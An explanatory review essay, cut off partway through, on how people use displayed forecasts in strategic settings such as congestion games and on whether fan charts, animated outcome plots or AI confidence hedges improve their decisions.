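# Human reliance on displayed predictions in strategic decisions, and whether showing their uncertainty helps

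## Predictions on a screen when the outcome depends on what others choose

People often make decisions with a model's forecast on screen while others, who may be looking at the same forecast, make theirs. For example, a ride-hailing driver with an empty car has to choose where to look for the next passenger, and the app offers a map to help. *Enhancing Uber’s Guidance Heatmap with Deep Probabilistic Models* (Yu, Ghulati and Eser, 2025) describes a map that forecasts earnings per hour for small areas of a city, highlights the ones that should pay above average, and refreshes every ten minutes.

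Suppose the map highlights the district around the main station. A driver who goes there alone will probably do well. If several hundred drivers read the map and go, they compete for the same passengers, each waits longer, and they may earn less than in the districts they left. The forecast could still have been a good description of the city before anybody saw it.

Drivers do act on such maps. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* uses an outage that hid the company's map of surge prices (the higher fares it charges where demand exceeds supply) from some of the drivers in 10 major cities. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves, and it raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70%. So a map can influence where many drivers go and still leave them better off. Yu and colleagues also report higher hourly earnings among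 drivers who saw their predictions, though that is a company's account of its own product.

Economists have long worried that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. The change can make the prediction more accurate or less. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip will display it prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts a quiet road, drivers fill it. Like those drivers, bidders who watch an advertising dashboard and voters who read polls see predictions about outcomes that depend on what others choose. Researchers want to know whether people in these situations choose better when the display shows how uncertain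 the prediction is, whether seeing the full outcome afterwards helps them, and when they trust the forecast too much or too little.

### A game with two locations

A decision is strategic when its payoff also depends on what other people or agents choose. Game theorists call any such situation a game. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one believes the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody would gain by changing their choice alone. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, point out that this requires people to choose sensibly given their beliefs and to have correct beliefs about each other. The drivers at the station chose sensibly given their beliefs, but they were wrong about how many others would come.

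*Visualization Equilibrium* (Kayongo, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment based on a simple game. A large crowd chooses between two locations, A and B, such as two beaches. If p is the share of people who go to A, everyone at A earns 40 − 30p points and everyone at B earns 80 − 60(1 − p), or 20 + 60p. This is a congestion game because people at each location earn less as it fills up, and earnings fall twice as fast with crowding at B as at A. The crowd is so large that one person's choice has no noticeable effect on p.

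| Share at A (p) | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 37 | 26 | 27.1 |
| 2/9 (about 0.22) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4/9 (about 0.44) | 26.7 | 46.7 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

A screen might forecast that 10% of people will choose A. At p = 0.10, A gives 37 points and B gives 26, so A looks better. If everyone chooses A for that reason, they each get 10 points, and a person who had chosen B instead would have earned 80.

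People have a reason to switch places unless both places pay the same. Setting 40 − 30p equal to 20 + 60p gives p = 2/9, and everybody then earns 33.3. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A crowd can reach it either if a fixed 2/9 of the people always go to A or if each person picks at random, with a 2/9 chance of choosing A.

It is not the best the crowd could do, however. Social welfare, meaning the total or average payoff of everyone in the game, works out as

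p(40 − 30p) + (1 − p)(20 + 60p) = 20 + 80p − 90p²,

and this peaks at p = 4/9, where the average is 37.8. Sending more people to A than the equilibrium does costs those at A something, but it relieves the crowding at B, and B is the place where crowding does more damage. The trouble is that at the peak a person at A earns 26.7 while a person at B earns 46.7. Anyone at A would gain by leaving, and as people leave, the average falls back towards 33.3. A forecaster who wants each person to choose well and a forecaster who wants the crowd to do well are therefore aiming at different values of p.

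Neither of them can set p directly. They can only choose what to display, and the crowd reacts to it. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict, and they observe that a developer who ignores this influence will see it as distribution shift. In machine learning generally, distribution shift means any change in the data a model encounters, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) considers only changes caused by deploying the model. For people reading a screen, the shift is the gap between the predicted outcome and the outcome after they react. In the example above, the screen showed 0.10 and the outcome was 1, a shift of 0.90.

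A forecast can come true even after everyone has read it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in the 1950s, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Morgenstern had thought it impossible. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast that people see, with both running from 0 to 1, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

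The no-jumps condition matters in the two-location game. If everyone went to whichever location looked better on the screen, p would be 1 for every forecast below 2/9 and 0 for every forecast above it. Only a forecast of exactly 2/9 could come true, and only by luck, because both locations would then look equally good. If people instead reacted more gradually, so that the share going to A was 0.6 minus half the displayed share (an invented rule), a forecast of 0.10 would produce 0.55, far from the forecast, but a forecast of 0.40 would produce 0.40. Kayongo and colleagues use the term "visualization equilibrium" for a displayed prediction that comes true when people see it and react to it. It need not match the Nash equilibrium, because it depends on how people actually behave. People may also behave differently when shown different charts, so two charts of the same numbers may have different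 visualization equilibria.

In a matching game, people gain by doing what others do (strategic complements), and in an avoiding game, they gain by doing what others don't (strategic substitutes). *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-person example of each. In its matching game, both players earn €25 if both pick R and €20 if both pick L. If they differ, the one who picked R gets €5 and the one who picked L gets €15. In its avoiding game, both players earn €15 if both pick R and €5 if both pick L. If they differ, the one who picked R gets €20 and the one who picked L gets €25. A shared forecast that everyone follows can help in the matching game but does harm in the avoiding game. Congestion games, such as the one with two locations, are avoiding games.

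### Doubt about the model and doubt about other people

A person looking at such a screen faces two kinds of uncertainty that are easily confused. Prediction uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that are possible under the model. Strategic uncertainty is a person's doubt about what the other people will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes strategic uncertainty as the question "What will the other players do?" and distinguishes it from doubts about the rules and payoffs of the game. A player can know every payoff exactly, as in the table above, and still not know where to go.

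Bruttel and colleagues also distinguish strategic uncertainty from ordinary chance. A lottery's odds may be known (risk) or unknown (ambiguity), but in both cases something outside the players sets them. When the outcome depends on other people's choices, the odds depend on how those people reason, including how they reason about the player. A player can try to work out what the others will do by imagining being in their position, but also has more ways to go wrong.

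A chart can show prediction uncertainty accurately and still leave out strategic uncertainty. Suppose the forecast of 10% at A comes from a model of groups of 30 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of choosing A. A pays better whenever 6 or fewer people choose it, which happens in about 97 groups out of 100. An accurate chart of this spread would therefore show that A is very probably the better choice. But the model describes people who have not seen the chart. If 55% of those who see it go to A, as under the gentler rule above, the share at A will be higher than almost any the chart displayed.

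Widening the range would not fix this, because the spread in the model's predictions and the crowd's reaction have different causes. The designer could also try to forecast the reaction, but it depends on what the screen shows, so each revised forecast would have to be revised again until the designer happened to find one that came true after people saw it.

The model behind Uber's map for drivers predicts a distribution of earnings for each place and time. Yu and colleagues list what makes earnings vary: the wait for a first request, abnormal swings in demand, the length and fare of the trip, and how promising the drop-off point is. They don't list other drivers' reactions to the map, though these would presumably affect the wait for a first request. The map also doesn't show drivers the spread of predicted earnings. Uber uses the spread as a filter, leaving an area unhighlighted if its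 forecast is high but too variable. The engineers say they might show drivers the spread later.

### What the screen shows before and after the choice

The simplest display is a point prediction, a forecast shown as a single number, such as "10% will choose A." It doesn't show how far off the forecast might be, so readers have to guess.

A fan chart, which central banks use for inflation forecasts, also shows the range of likely outcomes around a prediction. In *Anchors aweigh*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed people a fan chart with a red line for the most likely path, a dark band around it that should contain the outcome 70% of the time, and a lighter band that extends this to 90%. They explained in the accompanying text that the shading reflected past forecast mistakes. Fan charts suit quantities predicted over time, such as prices, and the fan usually widens to the right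 because the distant future is harder to predict.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) named the animated outcome display "hypothetical outcome plots", or HOPs, in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. Each frame of the animation shows one possible outcome, drawn at random from the model and plotted as if it were the actual result. In their version, each frame lasted 400 milliseconds. For the two-location game, the viewer would see two bars change height from frame to frame, with A's bar at 3 people, then 2, then 5. Viewers can judge how often A will be the better choice by counting the frames in which it is, without knowing what a confidence interval is. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that viewers get an imprecise picture because they watch only some of the frames, and that they have to combine those frames in their heads.

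Own-result feedback, which the literature calls bandit feedback, shows people only how their own choice turned out. Full feedback shows the whole outcome, including how far off the prediction was. Suppose the screen showed a prediction that 10% of people would choose A, you chose A, and so did 43% of the crowd. With own-result feedback, you would see only that you earned 27 points. With full feedback, you would also see that 43% chose A, compared with the predicted 10%, and that people who chose B earned 46 points.

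A player who knew the payoff formula could work out how the others had chosen from the 27 points alone, since only p = 0.43 fits. Real payoffs are seldom this easy to interpret. In the taxi game in *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (Zhang, Hartline and Hullman, 2024), players with own-result feedback learned only whether they had found a passenger. Finding none may have been due to too many rivals or to bad luck.

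### How far ahead people think

How people reason about each other might explain the 43%. A standard approach sorts people by how many steps ahead they think. Level-0 people ignore the reasoning of others. Level-1 people give their best response to a crowd of level-0s, and level-2 people respond to a mix of level-0s and level-1s. In Camerer and colleagues' general model of games, each person correctly judges the relative proportions of players at the levels below their own, but is overconfident in assuming that no one else thinks as far ahead as they do. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted the results of many experiments.

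Zhang and colleagues adapted the scheme to a shared screen. Level-0 drivers do not look at the screen and drive by habit, and the forecast describes those habits. Level-1 drivers each believe that no one else is reading the forecast. Level-2 drivers believe that 40% of the others are level-0 and 60% are level-1. The true mix is 30% level-0, 40% level-1 and 30% level-2.

The same numbers can be applied to the two locations, with the screen showing a forecast of 10% at A. Of the level-0s, 10% go to A, as forecast. A level-1 person takes the forecast as given, compares a payoff of 37 at A with 26 at B, and goes to A. A level-2 person expects all the level-1s to do this, and so expects the share at A to be 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64. At that share A would pay 20.8 and B 58.4, so the level-2 person goes to B. The actual share at A is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.43, so A pays 27.1 and B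 pays 45.8.

Unlike the level-1s, the level-2s chose the right place, even though they overestimated how many people would go to A. The average payoff is 37.8, very close to the most that the game allows. Nobody was aiming for this; it resulted from the mix of players. A crowd of only level-1s would earn 10 each, and a crowd of only level-2s would all go to B and earn 20 each, leaving A empty with a payoff of 40.

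Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, found something close to that last case. Their players chose between two identical roads, where an even split gives everyone a 60-minute journey. Fifty software agents running on the same language model received a tip about the less crowded road and a warning that others might follow the tip. About 96% of them took the other road, and the average journey took 95 minutes. Human groups of 20 averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw the tip and warning or just the previous day's travel times. Of the 118 people who saw the travel times and answered a questionnaire afterwards, 35 said they took the road that looked faster, and 62 said they usually took the one that looked slower because they expected others to switch. These opposite habits could cancel out and keep a group balanced,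 but people's memories of their own strategy are weak evidence that this happened. Ezaki and colleagues note that choosing by coin flip would also have produced an average of 62 minutes.

A weakness of the scheme is that choices at every higher level depend on what level-0 people do, and *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) lists both their behavior and other players' beliefs about it as open questions. If level-0s flip a coin instead of following the habits on the screen, half of them go to A. Level-1s who know this then prefer B (50 against 25), and level-2s, who now expect only 20% at A, prefer A (34 against 32), so every recommendation reverses. The choices also depend on what people are assumed to believe about each other. In an older version of the scheme, each person thinks that everyone else is exactly one level below.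 With the 10% forecast, level-1s then go to A, level-2s to B, level-3s to A, and so on. Bruttel and colleagues describe the same alternation in games where firms decide whether to enter a market. In a matching game, by contrast, each further step of thought pushes in the same direction.

Whether a person should choose the action that the display favors can depend on who else sees the forecast. Choosing a different action is second-guessing, whether the reasons are good or bad. The level-2s second-guessed the forecast and gained by it. The level-1s showed over-reliance, which means following a prediction when another choice has a higher expected payoff. If the forecast had been private, so that hardly anyone else could react to it, the share at A might have been 15%. A would then have paid 35.5 and B 29, and a person who second-guessed the forecast and avoided A would have shown under-reliance,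 which means ignoring a prediction when following it would pay more.

Researchers disagree about how such a screen should display its forecast. Some think it should show the uncertainty, so that people can see how far off the forecast might be and decide how much to rely on it. Others think it should show a single number, which people find easier to act on and which makes it easier to guess what everyone else will do. A third group says the best display depends on how far ahead the user thinks.

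## The case for showing the uncertainty

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to salt its roads overnight. Salting costs £2,000, and leaving the roads unsalted costs £10,000 in accidents and delays if they freeze. Salting is therefore worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 20%, because 20% of £10,000 is £2,000. The council sees only a forecast low of 2°C, but the right decision also depends on how large the forecast's errors tend to be. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the chance of frost is 16%, and the council should not salt. If the standard deviation is 4 degrees, the chance is 31%, and it should.

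Advocates of showing prediction uncertainty point to decisions that depend on the probability of a loss. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L, and people can't work out that probability from a point prediction alone. Similarly, a commuter who leaves early for a bus wastes five minutes, while leaving late may waste thirty, so the best time to leave depends on how far buses tend to stray from their predicted arrival times.

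Supporters also claim that readers take a prediction given as a bare number to be more certain than it is, and that they stop trusting the forecaster when it turns out wrong.

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes and builds on an experiment that tested the salting decision. Participants could spend a virtual budget on salt, and they lost money if a road they had left unsalted froze overnight. Those who saw the probability of a freeze made more accurate decisions than those who saw only a predicted low temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. This is good evidence that showing a probability helps, but weaker evidence for showing a spread. The decision requires the probability of a freeze, which people who see a range of temperatures still have to work out.

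Uncertainty can also make people put off a decision. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a hypothetical choice that Tversky and Shafir gave to students. Those who did not yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than those who knew, and they would pay a small sum to postpone the choice. A driver with an empty car loses potential earnings by waiting.

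### What people read into a bare number

The first part of the study by McMahon and colleagues is the best recent test of how readers interpret a point prediction. They recruited 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person judged five forecasts of inflation in invented economies and could earn a bonus for correct answers. The formats included a bare line, a fan chart, a range containing 99% of outcomes, a box-and-whisker plot, a speedometer dial, and a dot plot with one dot for each of nine forecasters.

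One question was "How much uncertainty does this chart show?" For the bare line the right answer was "Can't tell", and half of the public gave it. The other half chose answers indicating little uncertainty. Only 146 members of the public judged the bare line, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 58%. The question's wording also leaves some doubt about what the other half meant, because a person who picked "not at all uncertain" may have meant, correctly, that the chart showed no uncertainty.

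The results of a second question, about how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, are harder to explain away. Neither the bare line nor the dot plot contains enough information to answer it, as nearly all the experts recognized, but more than 75% of the public gave a probability anyway. With the fan chart, about half of the public picked the correct probability, 50 percentage points more than with the bare line. The other half could not read the probability off the fan chart, even though the text beside it explained what the bands meant.

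Around 80% of the public could identify the most likely value in every format, so the shading did not hide the main message. The public found the bare line easier to understand, rating it 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the fan chart. Experts rated them 6.2 and 5.8, respectively.

Weather forecasts may be an exception to the claim about bare numbers. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* cites several studies in which people often inferred some uncertainty from a weather forecast that showed none. It attributes the public's tolerance of uncertain weather forecasts to familiarity. If so, the misreading should be worst for unfamiliar predictions, such as how many people will turn up at a beach. The review also found that people trusted wide ranges less than single estimates in some studies and more in others.

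### After the forecast misses

In their second experiment, McMahon and colleagues studied how people responded to a forecast that turned out to be wrong. They report 1,600 UK participants but also call these 1,600 observations. Everyone did the experiment twice, once with each type of forecast, so there may have been closer to 800 people.

Participants saw 12 years of inflation figures and the central bank's past forecasts, then forecast inflation for the next three years. They were then shown the bank's forecast, either as a bare line or as a fan chart covering 70% or 90% of outcomes, and could revise their answers. Next they learned what inflation had been in the first of the three years. It differed from the bank's forecast by a small or large amount, upwards or downwards, at random. They revised again, saw an updated forecast from the bank in the same format, and revised a last time.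 Their pay depended on how accurate their forecasts were.

Economists call expectations "anchored" when they stay close to the central bank's forecast. At the start, 65% of participants had expectations for the final year within half a percentage point of the forecast. Seeing the forecast raised that share to 90%. After the forecast missed, the share fell back to 65%, and the updated forecast raised it only to 84%.

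The fan chart's effect on this pattern depended on the kind of miss. McMahon and colleagues call a miss "unlucky" if it took inflation away from the level the bank had predicted for the final year. The table shows how much further, in hundredths of a percentage point, people were from the bank's final-year forecast if they had seen a fan chart instead of a bare line. A negative number means the fan chart kept them closer. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

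| Point in the experiment | Effect of the fan chart | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | +3 | 1 to 5 |
| After the miss, all kinds | −1 | −4 to 2 |
| After an unlucky miss | −5 | −9 to −1 |
| After a large unlucky miss | −12 | −21 to −3 |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −25 | −37 to −14 |
| The same people, after the updated forecast | −4 | −13 to 5 |

The bare line had an advantage at first, as it had in earlier experiments by Rholes and Petersen, but it was tiny. After a large, unlucky upward miss, people who had seen the bare line moved 0.29 further from the bank's forecast than they did after other misses. The fan chart removed most of this extra distance. McMahon and colleagues compare the chart to an insurance policy, because readers who know that a miss is possible have less reason to abandon the forecaster when one happens.

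The comparison with insurance is fair, but it also shows the weakness of the result, because the fan chart does slightly worse most of the time. After milder misses, its readers were about 3 hundredths further from the bank's forecast than readers of the line. This offset the chart's benefit after large, unlucky, upward misses, so it made no measurable difference across all misses. On these figures, the two effects balance if roughly one miss in ten is large, unlucky and upward. A bank that thinks such misses are rarer, or that cares mainly about the first reaction to its forecast, could reasonably prefer the line.

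McMahon and colleagues also conclude that the protection lasts after the bank updates its forecast, but their estimates at that stage are small, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The update itself reversed much of the damage, whichever format people saw. McMahon and colleagues suggest that in real life people might stop listening to the bank after a bad miss, so the bank would have no second chance to win them back. Their experiment could not test this because participants had no choice about seeing the update.

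The fan chart also affected how sure people were of their own forecasts. Participants had to give bounds that would "almost certainly" contain the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them chose a range narrower than 1.25 points, the width that covered just the middle half of past inflation. The chart that shaded 90% of likely outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of those 1.25 points, and the one that shaded 70% had no clear effect at first. Even with the 90% chart, people's ranges were on average too narrow to cover half of the likely outcomes. The payment scheme may have contributed, because it paid more for narrower ranges.

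The wider 90% fan, however, protected against a bad miss about as well as the 70% fan. McMahon and colleagues conclude that admitting to uncertainty matters more for credibility than measuring it precisely.

### The Bank of England's retreat from fan charts

The paper came out in July 2026, during an argument at the Bank of England, where one of its authors works. Two years earlier Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, had reviewed the Bank's forecasting after a run of large errors. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other central banks had done about as badly, and recommended that the Bank eliminate its fan charts. According to the review, as quoted in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, the charts had "weak conceptual foundations", added little that the Bank could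 not communicate more directly, and attracted little public attention.

Bernanke still wanted the Bank to show its uncertainty, by publishing scenarios next to its central forecast, such as what would happen to inflation if energy prices jumped. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of his recommendations and agreed that fan charts had not worked well with the public, but it was less sure that scenarios could replace them. Economists who wrote about the review had mixed feelings too, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*.

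In April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, said that scenarios encouraged each member of the rate-setting committee to concentrate on their own view at the expense of a collective one (Cyprus Mail, *Bank of England economist critiques new forecasting strategy*, 2026). Taylor, another member of the committee, defended the fan chart in a speech that June, *Central reservations* (2026), and cited the experiments by McMahon and colleagues. He argued that the chart had suffered from faults in the forecasts that went into it, and that scenarios cannot supply a baseline probability distribution.

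Taylor's last point is a serious one for anyone in the town council's position. A scenario in which the temperature drops to −3°C shows the council what might happen, but not how likely that is. Without a probability, the council can't compare the cost of salt with the risk of ice. But the experiments don't settle the Bank's choice, because McMahon and colleagues compared fan charts with point predictions and left scenarios for later research.

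Their fan charts also had accurate bands, because the inflation figures came from a model and the bands came from simulations of the same model. A 90% band therefore contained 90% of the outcomes, whereas a real forecaster has to estimate the bands and may get them wrong. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, judged the Bank's fan charts for inflation to be relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should. Its charts for economic growth were less well calibrated. If inflation landed outside a 90% band several times in a row, readers might well trust the forecaster less than if there had been no band, but this is an open question.

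### Confidence scores and hedges in AI advice

Software that gives advice can show a confidence score with each answer or express uncertainty in words. Ideally, people would then accept the high-confidence answers and check the low-confidence ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. But in the paper's own question-answering experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

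A confidence score can help only if people have a better alternative when the score is low. In a 2026 paper on a puzzle task, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley describe an earlier experiment in which participants accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. This didn't improve their decisions, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants.

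The puzzle task shows how important it is to express doubt in the right place. In this task, a person who can see a target pattern, but not the pieces or the board, tells an AI which pieces to place. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged recordings of such games. When they saw the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't tell right ones from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message, and an expression of doubt wherever the placement was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the correct ones.

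The researchers could do this because they knew the answers. An AI has to rely on its own estimate of its uncertainty, which in this task was poor. Given one right and one wrong placement, that estimate would rate the wrong one as more uncertain about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the estimate determined where the hedges appeared, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The model's raw probabilities would have been an even worse guide, because they averaged 97% on moves of which only 53% were correct.

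Hedging a correct answer makes people doubt it when they should have accepted it. Whether accuracy goes up therefore depends on how well the system identifies the answers it is likely to get wrong. A designer can't conclude from a fall in acceptance alone that the display is working, because acceptance would also fall if the hedges were placed at random.

In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people saw a language model's uncertainty marked on single words or parts of words, on relations within the answer, or on the answer as a whole. Word-level marks made people agree with the AI more often and did not help them find its errors. Marks on relations or on the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers. Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

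Telling people once how accurate a system is overall did not get them to use it well either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, and 48.8% when they also saw explanations. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they could have scored about 76% by copying it. They relied on the AI too little, and there is no reason to think that more expressions of doubt would have corrected this.

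Uncertainty displays are sometimes criticized for lowering users' confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), which reports a small test of a scheduling tool, does suggest that people feel surer of their decisions without such a display. But their confidence had no significant relationship with how well they did the task. The samples were too small for this to prove much, though it is a reason not to treat confidence as a substitute for performance.

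### When everyone reads the same display

In the salting, inflation and AI-advice experiments, one participant's choice could not change what another earned. Participants' choices also had no effect on whether the road froze or which puzzle piece was correct. McMahon and colleagues study how a whole population reacts to a forecast, but they too paid each person for their own accuracy. Actual inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be, and the model that generated the experiment's inflation figures has a term for expected inflation. But the model did not use the participants' forecasts, so inflation followed a preset course however far those forecasts were from the bank's.

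These experiments can therefore show how a display changes a reader's opinion of the forecast, but not how it changes what readers expect of each other or what happens when thousands of them adjust at once. Both could matter more than the direct effect, as the game with two locations illustrates. In that game, the payoff is 40 − 30p at A and 20 + 60p at B, where p is the share of people at A.

The council's argument applies only partly to this game. Some mistakes do lose more points than others. Choosing A when everybody else does forfeits 70 points, while choosing B when nobody is at A forfeits 20. But the points from each choice change linearly with p, so a person's expected points depend only on the average of the possible shares. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the share at A will be 10% and a 30% chance that it will be 60%. A is better at the most likely share, but the average share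 is 25%, at which A gives 32.5 points and B gives 35. Somebody who wants the most points should therefore choose B, and could work that out from a screen that showed only the average.

The council needed the spread because its losses jump at 0°C. Payoffs in a game can also jump, for example if a beach's car park fills up, and the spread matters there too. Where payoffs change smoothly, a designer may gain more by showing the average instead of the most likely value than by adding bands. The two values differ when a forecast is lopsided, so people who looked only at a fan chart's line of most likely outcomes would be using the wrong number.

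Suppose next that the screen predicts 10% at A, as before. Some people follow the display and go there. The rest keep to their habits, and 10% of them go to A. How well the crowd does depends on how many follow:

| Share who follow the display | Share at A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.82 | 15.4 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| 40% | 0.46 | 26.2 | 47.6 | 37.8 |
| 0% | 0.10 | 37 | 26 | 27.1 |

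If showing the uncertainty cut the share of followers from 80% to 40%, the average payoff would rise by half. A cut from 40% to zero would erase most of that gain. The value of one person's reduced reliance therefore depends on how many others have reduced theirs, whereas in a solitary task it is fixed. Even at 40%, each follower earns 21 points less than each person at B.

An accurate display may also increase the number of followers. The chart for groups of 30, on which A was better about 97 times in 100, gives readers more reason to go to A than "10%" alone does. If the chart raised the share of followers from 40% to 80%, the crowd's payoff would fall by a third.

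Readers may also think about how the uncertainty will affect other readers. Someone who sees wide bands might go to A, expecting others to hesitate and A to be quieter as a result. Another might stay away, assuming that most people ignore the bands and look at the line. McMahon and colleagues asked participants to forecast inflation but not to predict other participants' forecasts, so their results don't show which assumption is more common.

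A reader who doubts a displayed prediction can't easily check it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that varied how certain an AI was, whether it was right, and how it explained itself. Participants could open the evidence behind each verdict, and under all of these conditions they relied on it to check the AI's claims. Drivers who wonder how many others are heading for the station have no such evidence, because the other drivers are still deciding.

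## The case for showing a single clear number

Suppose each member of a team would rather come into the office on a day when the others do. An app predicts that Tuesday will be the busiest day. If that is all it shows, everyone can come in on Tuesday and expect company. If it adds, accurately, that Wednesday and Thursday are each almost as likely to be the busiest, people may wonder which day their colleagues will pick, and the team could end up spread over three days.

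Supporters of a single number argue that showing a forecast's uncertainty makes each person doubt that others will follow it. This doubt can be a good reason not to follow the forecast, even for someone who believes it.

Showing uncertainty may leave both players worse off if it makes them doubt that the other will follow the forecast. In Bruttel and colleagues' matching game, R pays €25 if the other player also picks it and €5 if not, while L pays €20 if matched and €15 if not. R is therefore better only if the other player is more than 60% likely to pick it. Suppose a displayed forecast favors R, and players who see it without an uncertainty band think there is a 70% chance that the other will follow it. R is then worth €19 on average and L €16.50. If adding a band lowered that chance to 50%, without changing either player's own view of the forecast, R would be worth €15 and L €17.50. Both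 players would switch to L and earn €5 less each.

Some evidence suggests that people use a forecast more when they can act on it directly. In *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2020) asked students to forecast inflation and output in a simulated economy. Some saw the central bank's forecasts of inflation and output, which they could copy. Others saw its forecast of interest rates and had to work out what it implied for inflation and output. The first group's inflation forecasts matched the bank's 38% of the time, compared with 13% for the second group and 11% for students who saw no forecast. But every forecast in this experiment had an uncertainty band around it, so the result supports forecasting the quantity people need but doesn't show that the band should be removed.

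Kostyshyna and Petersen, in *The effects of communicating inflation uncertainty on household expectations*, come closer to testing the band itself. Showing uncertainty had no drawback for the level of inflation households expected or for how sure they were about it. But it weakened the link between the inflation they expected and their spending plans, and precise outlooks could have longer-lasting effects. A central bank that wants its forecasts to influence spending would see this as a disadvantage, although it may be sensible caution for a household.

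### How much weight readers give the forecast

Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, use a standard model of belief updating to explain why a band might matter. A person has a hunch about future inflation and then sees the bank's forecast. Each equals the true value plus a random error. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so an estimate that is usually close has high precision. If the hunch has precision ψ and the person thinks the forecast has precision ω, the best way to combine them is

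updated estimate = (ψ × hunch + ω × forecast) / (ψ + ω).

The forecast therefore gets a weight of ω/(ψ + ω). If ψ is 1, a reader who takes ω to be 4 gives the forecast a weight of 0.8. With a hunch of 4% and a forecast of 2%, that reader will expect 2.4%. If a band leads the same reader to lower ω to 1, the weight falls to 0.5 and the reader expects 3%.

Giving the forecast less weight also leaves people further apart. A second reader, whose hunch was 1%, would expect 1.8% with a weight of 0.8 and 1.5% with a weight of 0.5. The two readers started 3 points apart, and they end up 0.6 points apart at the higher weight but 1.5 points apart at the lower one. They are also less sure of their updated estimates at the lower weight, because the variance they attach to them, 1/(ψ + ω), is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

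Taken alone, this model implies that a reader who cares only about being right is better off seeing the band. Suppose the forecast's true precision is 1, but people who see a bare number treat it as 4. The variance of their actual errors is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, more than three times the 0.2 they expect. If they had known the true precision and used a weight of 0.5, the variance would have been 0.5.

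The case for showing only the number has to depend on how other people use the forecast, and the model doesn't include other people. If the outcome depends on what everyone expects, and everyone else gives the forecast a weight of 0.8, a reader who gives it a weight of 0.5 may predict the outcome less accurately than they do.

### Seven forecasters in one economy

Rholes and Petersen tested this with 245 participants at Simon Fraser University in Canada between October 2019 and January 2020. Participants forecast inflation one and two periods ahead for 30 periods, then repeated the task for another 30 periods with new shocks to the economy. They could earn money for accurate forecasts. They also stated how far off they expected their forecasts to be, and earned more for a smaller margin as long as inflation fell within it.

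The central bank was a computer program. About a third of the participants saw no forecast from it. Another third saw its forecast for the next five periods as a line of points. The rest saw the same points inside a shaded band, with a note that the band would contain inflation about 66% of the time. The band added no information, because the instructions already gave the size of the shocks, but it made the uncertainty more noticeable. Everyone who saw a forecast was also told that it was not a guarantee.

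About half of the participants played in groups of seven. Each group shared an economy, and the group's median (middle) forecasts fed into inflation:

inflation now = 1.54 × median forecast for the next period − 0.58 × median forecast for the period after + 0.08 × demand shock.

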